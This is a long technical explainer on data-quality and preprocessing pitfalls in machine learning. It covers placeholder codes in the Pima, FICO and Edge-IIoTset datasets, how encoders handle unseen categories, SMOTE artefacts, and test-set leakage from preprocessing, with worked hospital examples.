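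HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, has separate codes for "not asked", "asked but declined", "temporarily unknown" and "not applicable", among others. Many tables have only one code for all of these, and it may look like an ordinary value. In *A Catalog of Data Errors*, Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026) call such an entry a disguised missing value. In their example, a new employee hasn't supplied a tax number, but the database doesn't accept an empty field, so the record contains 12 345 678 901. People also type false values to protect their privacy or leave a default unchanged. A disguised value that occurs only a few times and resembles the real ones may be impossible to find.

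Automatic cleaning can also delete real values by mistaking them for placeholders. *Reading the Data Back* (2026) describes a program that deleted a genuine count of 100 this way, so a column containing 0, 50 and 100 seemed to have only two possible values. The paper's remedy is to drop a value only when the dataset's documentation marks it as a placeholder. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) also accepts evidence from the table itself, such as repeated conflicts with other columns, but does not treat a value as a placeholder merely because it is negative, large or rare.

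### Zeros in the Pima diabetes data

The Pima diabetes dataset covers 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes. Its file has no empty cells, but *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* counts zeros for insulin level in 374 women, skin-fold thickness in 227, blood pressure in 35 and glucose level in 5. These zeros are placeholders for missing measurements, whereas a zero for number of pregnancies is a real value.

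The average skin-fold thickness is 20.5 millimetres with the zeros included, according to *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data* (2026). Leaving out the 227 zeros raises the average to about 29.1 millimetres. Even so, *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection in Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) states that the zeros "are not NA placeholders".

Recognising that the zeros are missing values doesn't guarantee that they will be replaced soundly. *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification* and *A Machine Learning Framework for Pathway-Driven Therapeutic Target Discovery* (2025) both replace them with medians calculated separately for women with and without diabetes, which leaks the diagnosis into the data. The 374 women without an insulin result get one value if they have diabetes and another if they don't, so a decision tree could learn the class of nearly half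 the women from this column alone. This method can't fill in a new patient's missing value, because her diagnosis is what the model is supposed to predict.

*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification* tests a safer option, a naive Bayes model. Naive Bayes models multiply one term for each column, and this version leaves out the terms for missing values.

### Special codes in the FICO credit data

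The credit-scoring company FICO released a dataset of about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes. The dataset labels each applicant by whether they fell at least 90 days behind on payments. It uses -9 for no record, -8 for no usable accounts or credit inquiries, and -7 for "condition not met".

Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, used repayment rates to infer what -7 meant in two columns. In the column for months since the last missed payment, it most likely meant that the applicant had missed none in the past seven years, so they replaced it with 84 months. In the column for months since the last credit inquiry, which excludes the most recent seven days, they concluded that -7 meant an inquiry within those seven days and replaced it with 0. *TIP* (2017) takes -7 to mean no missed payments or no inquiries, the opposite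 reading for the inquiry column.

Logistic regression treats the code -7 as a number slightly below 0, so an applicant who hasn't missed a payment in years looks like someone who missed one even more recently than this month. Decision trees can isolate the code, so *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) leaves -7 and -8 in place for its tree models. *TIP* instead gives each code its own 0/1 column, which also works for simpler models.

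OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), a public version of the data, recodes all three placeholders as missing to suit models that aren't based on trees. This removes the false numbers but also the distinctions between them. If a designer then uses median imputation, applicants with no missed payments are recorded as having missed one at a typical date.

### Two spellings of zero in Edge-IIoTset

Placeholders did far more damage in Edge-IIoTset, a popular dataset of network traffic from an industrial testbed. Researchers use it to train models to distinguish attacks from normal traffic, and recent papers report accuracies of 99.27% and 99.94%. Galal (2026) found in *Provenance, Not Behaviour* that the preprocessing recipe distributed with the dataset reveals the correct labels to the models.

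Each row describes a packet of data. If the packet doesn't use a particular protocol, the columns for that protocol contain a zero, meaning "not applicable". But the dataset's creators processed the normal and attack traffic separately, and the zero came out as "0" in one set of files and "0.0" in the other. Researchers who follow the recipe then one-hot encode seven columns, which turns the two spellings into separate categories.

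The smaller of the dataset's two ready-made tables has 157,800 rows, of which 133,499 are attacks. One of the seven columns records the protocol name for packets that use MQTT, a messaging protocol common among sensors. Its entries are distributed as follows.

| Entry | Normal rows | Attack rows |
|---|---|---|
| "0" | 23,051 | 0 |
| "0.0" | 0 | 133,499 |
| Anything else | 1,250 | 0 |

A model can classify every row correctly by checking whether the entry is "0.0". It has learned which file the row came from and nothing about attacks. Three other columns, two for MQTT and one for DNS (the internet's system for looking up addresses), also reveal the class of every row. All four do the same in the larger table of 2,219,201 rows, most of which are normal.

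### How the audit works

Galal read every entry in the seven columns as text and calculated three measures.

The first is based on token purity. A token is a distinct entry, such as "0.0", and it is pure if all its rows belong to one class. A column's separation rate is the share of its rows with pure tokens. This rate was 1.0000 for each of the four columns.

Galal also trained a decision tree on each column alone and tested it on a held-out fifth of the rows. Accuracy was 1.0000 for the same four columns. For the other three, which describe web requests, it was 0.8460, exactly the majority baseline. These three columns still had separation rates between 0.19 and 0.40, so their baseline accuracy does not show that they are harmless.

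In the request method column, for example, "0" appears in 54,062 rows, all of them attacks, while "0.0" appears in all 24,301 normal rows and another 72,241 attacks. Attacks are the majority under both spellings, so the tree always predicts an attack. Its accuracy is no better than the baseline, even though "0" appears only in attacks.

The last measure, normalised mutual information, shows how far knowing the entry reduces uncertainty about the class. Uncertainty here means entropy, H, which is zero when there is only one possibility. The usual formula, which reproduces Galal's figure for the MQTT protocol column, is

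NMI = 2 × [H(class) − H(class | entry)] / [H(class) + H(entry)]

The score is 0 if a column's entry and the class are unrelated, and 1 if each determines the other. The MQTT protocol column scores 0.9649 rather than 1 because normal rows have two possible entries, so the class doesn't fully determine the entry.

A high score on any of these measures does not prove a fault, since a real sign of an attack could also appear only in attack rows. Galal therefore compared the classes of rows containing "0" and "0.0". Both spellings mean that the protocol was absent, so the traffic itself cannot explain why one appears only in normal rows and the other only in attack rows.

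Gaussian naive Bayes assumes that the columns are independent within each class, so it should perform poorly on attacks that show up only in combinations of columns. A perfect score on real traffic is therefore another warning sign, because the table probably reveals the class labels.

### Why the fault is easy to miss

A program that reads a column as numbers converts "0" and "0.0" to the same value, so a researcher who inspects the numbers sees nothing wrong. Columns that also contain words, such as MQTT topic names, normally stay as text, so both spellings can reach the encoder.

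Choosing another encoding doesn't help. Label and ordinal encoding give the two spellings different integers. Frequency encoding replaces each entry with how often it occurs, which is 14.6% for "0" and 84.6% for "0.0" in the MQTT protocol column. It would hide the difference only if the two spellings were equally common. A decision tree can split on any of these numbers, and Galal's trees had an accuracy of 1.0000 on each of the four columns under all four encodings.

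Galal also suggests that researchers rarely investigate a result that looks like success, and that following the dataset's own instructions seemed the cautious choice.

The same fault could arise in a hospital dataset. If the records of patients who deteriorated came from an intensive-care database that uses "Unknown" for a missing value, and the other patients' records came from a ward database that uses "unknown", a model could classify many patients by the capital letter. Galal hasn't yet audited other security datasets but expects similar faults in them, because researchers often record attacks and normal traffic in separate sessions.

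### Results after correction

Galal's corrected protocol makes four changes:

1. Replace every spelling of an absent value, including "0", "0.0", "null" and an empty cell, with a single code before encoding.
2. Remove duplicate rows before splitting the data, so that no test row is a copy of a training row.
3. Describe long text entries by properties such as length and mix of characters, so that models can't memorise the exact text of an attack.
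4. Drop any column that still separates almost all the rows.

Galal compared six models under the original recipe and the corrected protocol, using five-fold cross-validation repeated three times. The table gives accuracy and macro-F1, which is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value when that class counts as positive.

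| Model | Accuracy, original recipe | Accuracy, corrected | Macro-F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1.0000 | 0.9752 | 0.9503 |
| Random forest | 1.0000 | 0.9658 | 0.9343 |
| Decision tree | 1.0000 | 0.9610 | 0.9271 |
| Small neural network | 0.99998 | 0.9095 | 0.7858 |
| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.8993 | 0.7567 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 1.0000 | 0.8742 | 0.6995 |
| Always predicting "attack" | 0.8460 | 0.8460 | 0.4583 |

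Under the original recipe, five of the six models scored 1.0000 in all 15 tests. After the leak was corrected, naive Bayes's macro-F1 fell by 0.3005, and its accuracy was less than three points above the majority baseline. Gradient boosting still did well, so the traffic contains real signs of attacks. Two larger neural networks also had an accuracy of 1.0000 under the original recipe, but their macro-F1 fell by more than 0.21 without the leak, so complex models are no safer from this problem.

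On the larger table, naive Bayes fell from an accuracy of 1.0000 to 0.5203. Always predicting "normal" would have scored at least 0.68.

Galal didn't test every combination of the four changes, so the placeholders may not have caused the whole drop. But duplicates made up only 0.52% of the smaller table, and the treatment of long text made little difference. In the single-column tests, the placeholders alone were enough for a perfect score.

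It is harder to tell which published results are affected, because many papers don't describe their preprocessing in enough detail. Studies that left out the four columns are unaffected. Galal points to a paper by Hasan and colleagues whose confusion matrix shows no errors in 30,440 test rows. They used label encoding, which preserves the leak, but Galal could not confirm which columns they included.

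### Withholding a type of device

Galal then rebuilt the dataset from the raw recordings, processing all the files the same way. The result, AgriEdge, has 1,276,122 rows and covers five kinds of farm device. None of the seven columns separates more than 2.9% of the rows.

A random forest reached a balanced accuracy of 0.9988 on a random split into training and test rows. But a farm may later add a device the model has never seen, so Galal also trained without any of the normal traffic from one device. The test set then combined that traffic with a fifth of the attacks.

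For sensors that measure soil moisture, water level or pH, every model except naive Bayes still scored at least 0.988. With temperature and humidity sensors withheld, the same models scored between 0.91 and 0.94. But when Galal withheld the device that uses Modbus, a protocol for controlling industrial equipment such as irrigation pumps, the random forest fell to 0.5083, about the same as guessing. The small neural network did best, at 0.8164. Naive Bayes, which had been the worst model on every other device, came second at 0.8068.

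The random forest's macro-F1 in the Modbus test was 0.3098. This score and the balanced accuracy are consistent with a model that catches nearly all the attacks but also flags about 98% of normal Modbus traffic. Such a model would send a farmer an alarm for almost every routine pump command.

The model failed because its training data included no normal traffic of this kind. The placeholder fault can't explain the failure, because Galal had already removed it. Galal ran the test only once, with one Modbus device, so it isn't clear whether other control equipment would cause the same problem.

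### When the missing value is in the answer

Placeholders can also distort the class labels used to train or test a model. Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, used Meta's language model LLaMA 3.1 to turn 947 Dutch radiology reports into a table. For each finding, such as an infarct (tissue killed by a lack of blood), the correct entry could be "present", "absent" or "missing", where "missing" meant that the report didn't mention the finding.

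The model's most common mistake was to confuse "missing" with "absent". When Mouheb and colleagues merged the two labels, these mistakes became correct answers.

| Finding | Reports that don't mention it | Balanced accuracy, "missing" kept separate | Those reports left out | "Missing" merged with "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarcts in the cerebellum | 53% | 85% | 90% | 99% |
| Splinter infarcts (small and streak-like) | 55% | 86% | 90% | 100% |
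| Microbleeds | 39% | 94% | 96% | 99% |

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged across the classes. In a set of 100 reports, 10 might describe an infarct, 37 rule one out and 53 not mention one. A model that gets the first two groups right but labels 24 of the 53 as "absent" would score 100%, 100% and 55%, an average of 85%. Merging "absent" and "not mentioned" into one class would raise the average to 100% without any change in the model.

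Mouheb and colleagues call the merged figures optimistic. Merging had a small effect on some other findings, including brain shrinkage, where balanced accuracy changed by no more than three points. Merging is reasonable if a researcher only wants to find reports that describe an infarct, because "absent" and "missing" both mean that the report doesn't describe one.

A patient whose report doesn't mention an infarct may still have one. Some datasets make it easy to assume otherwise. *MOSAIC* (2025), a system for classifying radiology reports, includes instructions to use -1 both for findings that a report rules out and for those it doesn't mention. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-examined chest X-rays. The original reports had not mentioned up to 43.8% of the enlarged hearts that at least one of them saw. If a designer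 labels these patients negative, a correct detection counts as a false positive and a miss counts as a true negative.

Separating the two labels won't fix every error. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) compared labels taken from knee MRI reports with expert readings. Fluid in the joint was a particular problem. Although 88% of the reports mentioned it, they often described it as absent when the experts marked it as present, probably because the experts and the original radiologists disagreed about how much fluid counts.

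### When "Unknown" is the right category

Sometimes "Unknown" is the most accurate entry. If a patient arrives unconscious and the clerk can't find out where they came from, replacing "Unknown" with "emergency" would invent a fact. Keeping "Unknown" lets the model learn the risk for such patients, as with any informative missing value. This is presumably why Somvanshi and colleagues call the "Unknown" entries in their crash records "meaningful".

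An "Unknown" category is useful only if it means roughly the same thing in every row. Patients to whom a question doesn't apply should have their own category, and so should those who refused to answer, if there are enough of them for a model to learn from. With only a dozen refusals among 20,000 training stays, the designer might as well merge them with "Unknown". If the designer can work out the actual value from the code, as with the 84 months in the credit data, they should use that value instead of a category.

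As with lactate orders, timing matters too. Suppose clerks in the invented hospital replace "Unknown" once relatives arrive, but rarely do so if the patient dies or moves to intensive care first. In the finished records, "Unknown" would be more common among patients who deteriorated, so a model trained on those records would overestimate the risk for patients who are "Unknown" only because they have just arrived. The designer can recover the earlier entries only if the hospital's software keeps a history of changes.

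## One-hot encoding and categories the model has not seen

Unlike "Unknown", which occurred in the training data, an admission source that first appears after training has no column in the encoded table. Under some settings, the program gives it the code of an existing category, so the model scores the patient as a member of the wrong group.

### Building the columns

Suppose the invented hospital now records admission source as Home, Transfer, Clinic or Unknown. The table shows its 20,000 training stays and two ways to encode them.

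| Source | Training stays | Deteriorated | All four columns | Home dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 14,000 | 210 (1.5%) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Transfer | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Clinic | 3,000 | 90 (3%) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Unknown | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The four columns always add up to 1, so any three of them determine the fourth. This redundancy causes trouble in some linear models. In logistic regression, adding 1 to the intercept and subtracting 1 from all four weights changes no prediction, so no single set of weights is best. Designers can avoid this by dropping one column, whose category becomes the reference. With Home as the reference, the model is

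log-odds = a + b × Transfer + c × Clinic + d × Unknown + other columns

The intercept a now applies to patients from Home, and each other category's weight is its difference from Home in log-odds. If there are no other columns, b is about 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.3. Dropping the Home column loses no information as long as every patient belongs to one of the four categories.

### How a field hospital becomes Home

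After a flood, a field hospital opens nearby and starts sending patients. The clerks enter "Field hospital", which was not in the training data. By default, scikit-learn's encoder stops with an error, and the ward alert gives the patient no score. A designer may therefore prefer the "ignore" setting, which puts a 0 in every column. With the Home column dropped, the patient's code is then 0, 0, 0, the same as for Home, the safest group. Scikit-learn's *Preprocessing data* states that unknown categories "will have the same mapping as the dropped category".

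Suppose 12% of the field hospital's patients deteriorate, and one of them has vital signs that multiply the odds by four. The correct risk is 35%, but the model starts from Home's 1.5% and predicts 5.7%. A hospital that flags risks above 10% would not flag this patient.

The program prints a warning that it will encode the unknown category as all zeros, but not that all zeros already means Home, and it keeps running. Decoding the table afterwards hides the problem. In the user guide's example, an encoder trained on "male" and "female" receives "unknown" and decodes it as "female". scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), the release notes for June 2026, lists no changes to this encoder.

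The designer may set the reference category by accident. If scikit-learn is set to drop the first category, it drops the first in alphabetical order, which here is Clinic, and the field hospital's patients start from 3% instead of 1.5%. New spellings cause the same problem as new places. If a clerk types "transfer" without the capital letter, or leaves the cell blank when the training data had no blanks, the encoder treats the entry as a new category. When Home is the reference, the patient then gets the same encoding as a patient from Home.

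Keeping all four columns gives a new category its own code (0, 0, 0, 0). But no training row had that code, so the prediction is a by-product of how the model works. Logistic regression uses the intercept alone. If training lightly penalises the weights but not the intercept, the intercept settles near the plain average of the four groups' log-odds, which corresponds to a risk of 4.7%. A decision tree may separate only Transfer and Unknown, the two high-risk groups. The new category is neither, so the tree again treats it like a known category, giving it the same 1.8% risk as patients from Home and Clinic.

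### Why a random test set rarely shows it

When a designer sets aside a random fifth of the rows for testing, a category is missing from the training rows only if all its rows fall in the test set. For a category with k rows, the chance of this is about 0.2 to the power k, which is 20% for one row, 0.8% for three and about one in ten million for ten. The test set may therefore contain a few unseen categories, but they cover almost none of its rows.

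Cross-validation has the same limitation. Chuang and colleagues studied 412 dialysis patients, one of whom had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. In five-fold cross-validation, that patient is in the test fold once, when no training row has the category, so this affects one prediction in 412. Chuang and colleagues also repeated their whole procedure on a second dataset, but they fitted new encoders there, so no encoder had to process another site's categories.

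A new site or year is different because it can add hundreds of patients in a new category. Suppose 400 of the next 10,000 stays come from the field hospital, and 48 of those patients deteriorate. A model with Model A's sensitivity and specificity would catch about 29 of them and raise 18 false alarms. If the collision stops it from flagging any of the 400, it misses all 48, including the 29 it would have caught, but avoids the 18 false alarms. Overall accuracy therefore falls by only about 0.11 percentage points, too little to notice.

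### Categories with very few patients

A category with only a few training examples can be nearly useless. Suppose the hospital adds a fifth source, Ship, with three training patients, all of whom deteriorated. If nothing limits the weights, logistic regression keeps increasing the weight for Ship, and the predicted risk for Ship patients approaches 100%. Three out of three is weak evidence for a risk that high, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 100%.

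A penalty on large weights prevents this but pulls the weight towards zero. If the Home column is dropped, a weight of zero means the same risk as Home, so a strong penalty makes patients from ships look like the safest group. If all the columns are kept, the penalty pulls their predicted risk towards a middle value. This is one reason the reference page for scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder* warns that dropping a column can bias penalised linear models.

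Trees tend to ignore such a column because separating three rows from 20,000 improves the fit very little, and some programs don't allow groups that small. The tree then groups the patients from ships with everyone else who isn't Transfer or Unknown. With the same three patients in the training data, one model can predict a risk near 100% and another about 1.8%.

Chuang and colleagues' data include several small groups. Eight patients had moderate aortic regurgitation, a leaking valve, and five of them had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 41% of all patients. The 95% interval for five out of eight is roughly 31% to 86%, so the column can't show whether the group's risk is higher than average.

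The usual remedy is to merge rare categories. In scikit-learn, the designer can set a minimum number of rows per category or a maximum number of columns, and the encoder puts the remaining categories into one "infrequent" column. Merging gives the model more cases to learn from, but it assumes the rare groups have similar risks.

### SMOTE on encoded columns

SMOTE produces fractions in 0/1 columns. If a deteriorating patient came from Home, the neighbour came by Transfer, and the random number is 0.37, the synthetic patient has 0.63 in the Home column and 0.37 in the Transfer column.

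Logistic regression applies 37% of the weight for Transfer. A decision tree can do worse by splitting on the fractions themselves. Only synthetic rows contain fractions, and SMOTE labels all of those rows as deteriorated, so a Transfer value between 0.01 and 0.99 always indicates deterioration in the training data. No real patient has such a value. The tree has learned to recognize how a row was made, as with the two spellings of zero in Edge-IIoTset.

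van den Goorbergh and colleagues mention two ways around this: rounding the synthetic values, or using a version of SMOTE for mixed columns. Rounding turns the example into an ordinary patient from Home. It doesn't change how SMOTE chose the neighbour, however, and *SMOTE-ENC* (2021) points out that one-hot encoding can add many dimensions to that search.

SMOTE-NC, the standard version for mixed columns, leaves the categories unencoded. It measures the distance between two patients as

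distance² = sum of squared differences in the numeric columns + C² × number of categorical columns that differ

Here C is the median of the numeric columns' standard deviations within the rare class. SMOTE-NC interpolates the numeric values as before and gives each categorical column the most common value among the neighbours. If three of five neighbours have Transfer as their source, the synthetic patient gets Transfer too. A source with only three patients will rarely be the most common among the neighbours, so synthetic patients will rarely have it.

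Because the vote is separate for each column, it can also combine categories that never occur together, such as a planned admission from a ship. Sakho, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Mixed Features for Imbalance Data Oversampling*, measured how often this happens. They ran 50 simulations of a table with 5,000 rows, nine numeric columns and two categorical columns. In 90% of SMOTE-NC's synthetic rows, the combination of categories also appeared among real cases of the rare class. A gradient-boosting model trained with these rows had an AUPRC of 0.860, compared with 0.903 without resampling.

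Two other methods generated the numeric columns in the same way and differed only in how they chose categories. One took a vote among five neighbours and reached an AUPRC of 0.870, while the other copied the nearest neighbour's whole combination and reached 0.952. The simulation favoured copying because it allowed few combinations in the rare class. Implausible combinations can't fully explain SMOTE-NC's lower AUPRC, because another method produced them just as often and reached 0.922. On a bank's private customer data, SMOTE-NC lowered AUPRC by 28% relative to no resampling.

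### Filling the 0/1 columns instead of the category

Fractions can be useful for marking a missing value, as when Lenz and colleagues filled the gaps in each 0/1 column with the column's mean. In the invented hospital, a blank admission source would become 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, which a tree can distinguish from the 0s and 1s of a recorded source.

Without missing indicators, this worked better than filling in the most common category for four of the 13 classifiers: random forests (p = 0.046), the related extremely randomised trees (p = 0.030) and two of the four nearest-neighbour classifiers. Chance alone would usually produce fewer than four results below 0.05, though the classifiers shared the same datasets. It did not help logistic regression (p = 0.81), which can't isolate an in-between value. These fractions are safer than SMOTE's because they also occur in new patients' rows, where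 they have the same meaning as in training.

### What each encoding does with a new category

The table shows how different encodings handle "Field hospital" when admission source is the only column. The correct risk is still 12%. For the two methods that depend on a tree's splits, the tree separates Home and Clinic from Transfer and Unknown.

| Encoding | Treatment of "Field hospital" | Predicted risk |
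|---|---|---|
| One-hot, default setting | the program stops with an error | none |
| One-hot, Home dropped, unknowns ignored | same code as Home | 1.5% |
| One-hot, all columns kept, unknowns ignored | zeros in every column | 4.7% in lightly penalised logistic regression |
| One-hot with an "infrequent" column | joins the rare sources | the rare sources' combined risk |
| Label encoding, unknowns set to −1 | joins the lowest integers, Clinic and Home | 1.8% |
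| Native categories in R's randomForest | joins the last category on the list, Unknown | 10% |
| Target encoding | average outcome in training | 3% |

An explicit "other" column works only if some training rows use it. The user guide shows how to reserve columns for categories that haven't occurred yet, but the model can't learn anything from a column that is always 0 in training. With Home dropped and a penalty on the weights, that column's weight stays at zero, and the model again scores a patient with a new category as Home. The "infrequent" column avoids this because it contains real patients, but only if the designer sets a limit that makes some categories infrequent. Otherwise, scikit-learn encodes the new category as all zeros.

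Some tree programs split on categories directly, sending a set such as {Home, Clinic} one way and the rest the other. *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (Au, 2017) examines what happens when a category is on the program's list but absent from the training rows at a split. In the version of R's randomForest that Au studied, the branch such a category took depended on details of the code. With two classes and fewer than ten categories, it went the same way as the last category on the list, so reordering the list could change the prediction. With two classes and more than ten categories, it always went to the branch with fewer cases of the first class, so swapping the order of the classes could change the prediction.

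This can also happen to categories that occur in training. Each tree in a random forest uses a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, and about 5% of those samples would contain none of the three patients from ships. Earlier splits can also leave a branch without Transfer patients. Au discusses simple fixes, such as stopping at the split and predicting from all the training rows that reached it, or sending the patient down both branches and averaging the results. Stopping at the first split would give the field hospital's patients a predicted risk of 3%. In tests on three real datasets, Au found that the way absent categories are handled could change performance dramatically.

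Target encoding replaces each category with its outcome rate in training, which can leak the outcome if the designer does it carelessly. It needs only one column, so it suits lists as long as postcodes. scikit-learn pulls the rates of rare categories towards the overall rate:

code = λ × category's rate + (1 − λ) × overall rate, where λ = n / (n + m)

Here n is the number of training rows in the category and m is a smoothing factor. With m = 20, the three patients from ships get a code of about 16% instead of 100%. But scikit-learn's automatic setting calculates m as the variance of the outcome within the category divided by the overall variance. All three patients deteriorated, so the variance within the category and m are both zero, and the code is 100%. Because the automatic setting does no smoothing when every row in a category has the same outcome, even if the category is tiny, the designer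 should set m by hand.

A new category gets the overall rate of 3%, a more cautious guess than Home's 1.5%. Clinic's rate is also 3% in this example, so the model can't distinguish a new category from Clinic.

Published comparisons of encodings provide little evidence about how they handle new categories. In Chuang and colleagues' study, one-hot encoding had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for both target encoding and frequency encoding. When they used ROSE, which randomly generates synthetic cases near real ones, the three encodings did not differ significantly. These results come from one dataset, where nearly every category in a test fold also occurred in training.

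The model cannot learn the 12% from any encoding, because the training data contain no patients from the field hospital. During development, scikit-learn's default error is useful because it shows that a category is new. In live use, the hospital could choose the "warn" setting, which puts unknown categories in the "infrequent" column if there is one and issues a warning each time. Staff could then assess the field hospital's patients without relying on the score until enough outcomes are known to retrain the model.

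## Preprocessing before the test data are set apart

If the invented hospital uses all its stays, including the 10,000 in the test set, to calculate medians, list categories and generate synthetic patients with SMOTE, it builds the model partly from the data meant to test it.

Preprocessing the data before setting the test rows apart can cause leakage, the use of information that would not be available in practice. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews from 17 fields in which such errors affected 329 papers. Leakage can also come from a column the model should not have, such as a record of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure, or from a test set that does not represent the cases of interest, such as one that contains earlier dates than the training data. Setting the test rows apart first fixes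 neither problem, and it would not have removed the two spellings of zero in Edge-IIoTset.

It does prevent leakage through preprocessing. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for finding leakage, calls this kind common in biomedical work, where researchers often treat rescaling columns or discarding some of them as cleaning that comes before the modelling. What reaches the model depends on the step:

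- **Test features only.** A median calculated from all the stays uses the test patients' lactate results but not their outcomes.
- **Test labels.** Target encoding on all the stays puts the test patients' outcomes into a column that the model reads.
- **Test cases themselves.** If a designer copies rows before the split, the same patient can be in both the training and the test data.

### Steps that ignore the labels

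Many researchers consider a preprocessing step harmless if it doesn't use the labels. *Beyond Binary Classification*, the diabetes study, computed the medians it used to fill missing values from all 15,356 participants before setting a quarter of them aside for testing. It argues that "this does not introduce label leakage" because the medians use no outcome information. The columns it filled include fasting glucose, which is missing for a substantial share of participants because the survey measured it only in a morning subsample.

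The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* makes the same argument. It allows a researcher with 50 samples to pick the 1,000 columns that vary most before cross-validation, because this "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage".

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, tested this advice and found that it can fail. They simulated data with a numeric outcome, kept the eight columns with the highest variance across the training and test rows combined, and then fitted a linear regression. The model did worse on the test rows than on new data. A column may be selected because a test row has an extreme value in it, and extreme values magnify the error from a badly estimated weight. New rows are less extreme in those columns. In one setting with 100 columns and 20 to 25 training rows, the test result would have led a designer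 to replace the model with a constant prediction, even though the model did better on new data.

Merging rare categories can bias the result in the other direction. Suppose the outcome depends only on the category, with a variance of 1 between categories. A designer merges every category that appears only once in the whole table and predicts the average outcome, 0, for the merged group. If one row is held out for testing, it still counts towards its category's total, so a category with one training row and one test row is not merged, and the model predicts the test row perfectly. For a new patient whose category has only one row in the table, the model would predict 0, because that category has been merged.

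With 100 equally common categories and 100 training rows, Moscovich and Rosset's formulas give an average squared error of 0.37 on the held-out row and 0.73 on new ones, so the held-out estimate is about half the true error. With 1,000 training rows, the difference is below 0.001. When they used a higher cutoff and added noise to the outcomes, the held-out estimate could be either too low or too high.

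In these examples the bias disappears as the number of training rows grows, but that isn't guaranteed for every label-free step. Moscovich and Rosset constructed one that leaves every row already in the table unchanged but replaces any new row with a constant. A model could then have no error in testing and be useless afterwards, however much data it had. Nobody would choose such a step, but it shows that a step isn't safe just because it ignores the labels.

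A median over thousands of rows is much less risky. In the invented hospital, about 4,400 of the 20,000 training stays would have a lactate result, and the test set would add 2,219 more. With samples this large and results rounded to one decimal place, the median would usually be 1.6 with or without the test set, so the leak would change nothing. The diabetes study has a similar number of rows and few columns, so its medians probably did no visible harm, although the paper's argument for this does not hold in general.

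Preprocessing the data before splitting them is widespread. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers in *Science* over a year and a half that used cross-validation, and seven of them had preprocessed the whole dataset, without using the labels, before cross-validating. The user guide for LIBSVM, a popular program for support vector machines, recommended rescaling all the data before splitting them.

### What each mistake adds

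*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared five mistakes under the same conditions. It used six public and two synthetic datasets of 150 to 6,366 rows, and three kinds of model (logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a random forest). For each mistake and each of five random splits, Sharma trained every model once correctly and once with the mistake, giving 600 pairs. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points.

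| Mistake | What reaches the model | Change in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median imputation on all rows | test features | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |
| Rescaling on all rows | test features | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data | test cases | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Choosing columns with all the labels | test labels | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
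| Target encoding with all the labels | test labels | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |

The two steps that ignore the labels had almost no effect on average. But Sharma tested imputation by deleting 20% of the values completely at random. The imputation result is therefore weak evidence about tables where values are missing for reasons related to the value itself or the outcome, or where a column has so few recorded values that a handful of test rows could change its median.

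Sharma studied column selection by adding at least 150 columns of pure noise to each dataset and keeping up to 25 columns that best separated the classes. With so many noise columns, some will separate the classes by chance. If the designer selects columns using all the labels, including those for the test rows, the selected noise columns will also happen to separate the classes in the test rows, so they will seem to work there.

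Target encoding, which replaces a category with its outcome rate, leaks test data more directly. For example, an admission source might have only two patients, one in the training data who stayed well and one in the test data. If the designer computes the rates from the whole table, the source's code is 50% when the test patient deteriorated and 0% otherwise, so the model can use the code to predict that patient's outcome. With 50 patients in the category, one outcome changes the rate by only two percentage points.

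Sharma measured this with a category column unrelated to the outcome, so any gain had to come from the leak. For logistic regression, the inflation fell steadily as the categories grew.

| Average cases per category | Inflation of AUROC, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.87 |
| 5 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.61 |

Encoding this way is therefore much riskier for a column of postcodes or device addresses, where many categories have only a few rows, than for a column with four admission sources.

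The effect also depends on the model. Copied test rows raised the random forest's AUROC by 2.55 points and logistic regression's by only 0.65, presumably because a forest can memorise individual rows. Choosing columns using all the labels, including those of the test rows, added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and nearest neighbours but only 0.74 for the forest, which can ignore many useless columns by itself.

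The ranking of the three harmful mistakes is only a rough guide. Sharma chose how many rows to copy and how many noise columns to add, and different choices would have given different averages. Four of the eight datasets also had a correct AUROC above 0.98, which left almost no room for inflation. By contrast, target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where the correct AUROC was about 0.70.

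### Imputation that uses the outcome: civil-war forecasts

Median imputation can pass only one number per column from the test data into training. A more elaborate method fills each cell from the other values in its row, and if the outcome is one of those values, the filled cell can reveal it. The class-specific medians in the Pima diabetes data leak the outcome in the same way. Whether the imputation includes the outcome column matters more than how complex the method is, since a method like missForest does not use the labels if the designer leaves them out.

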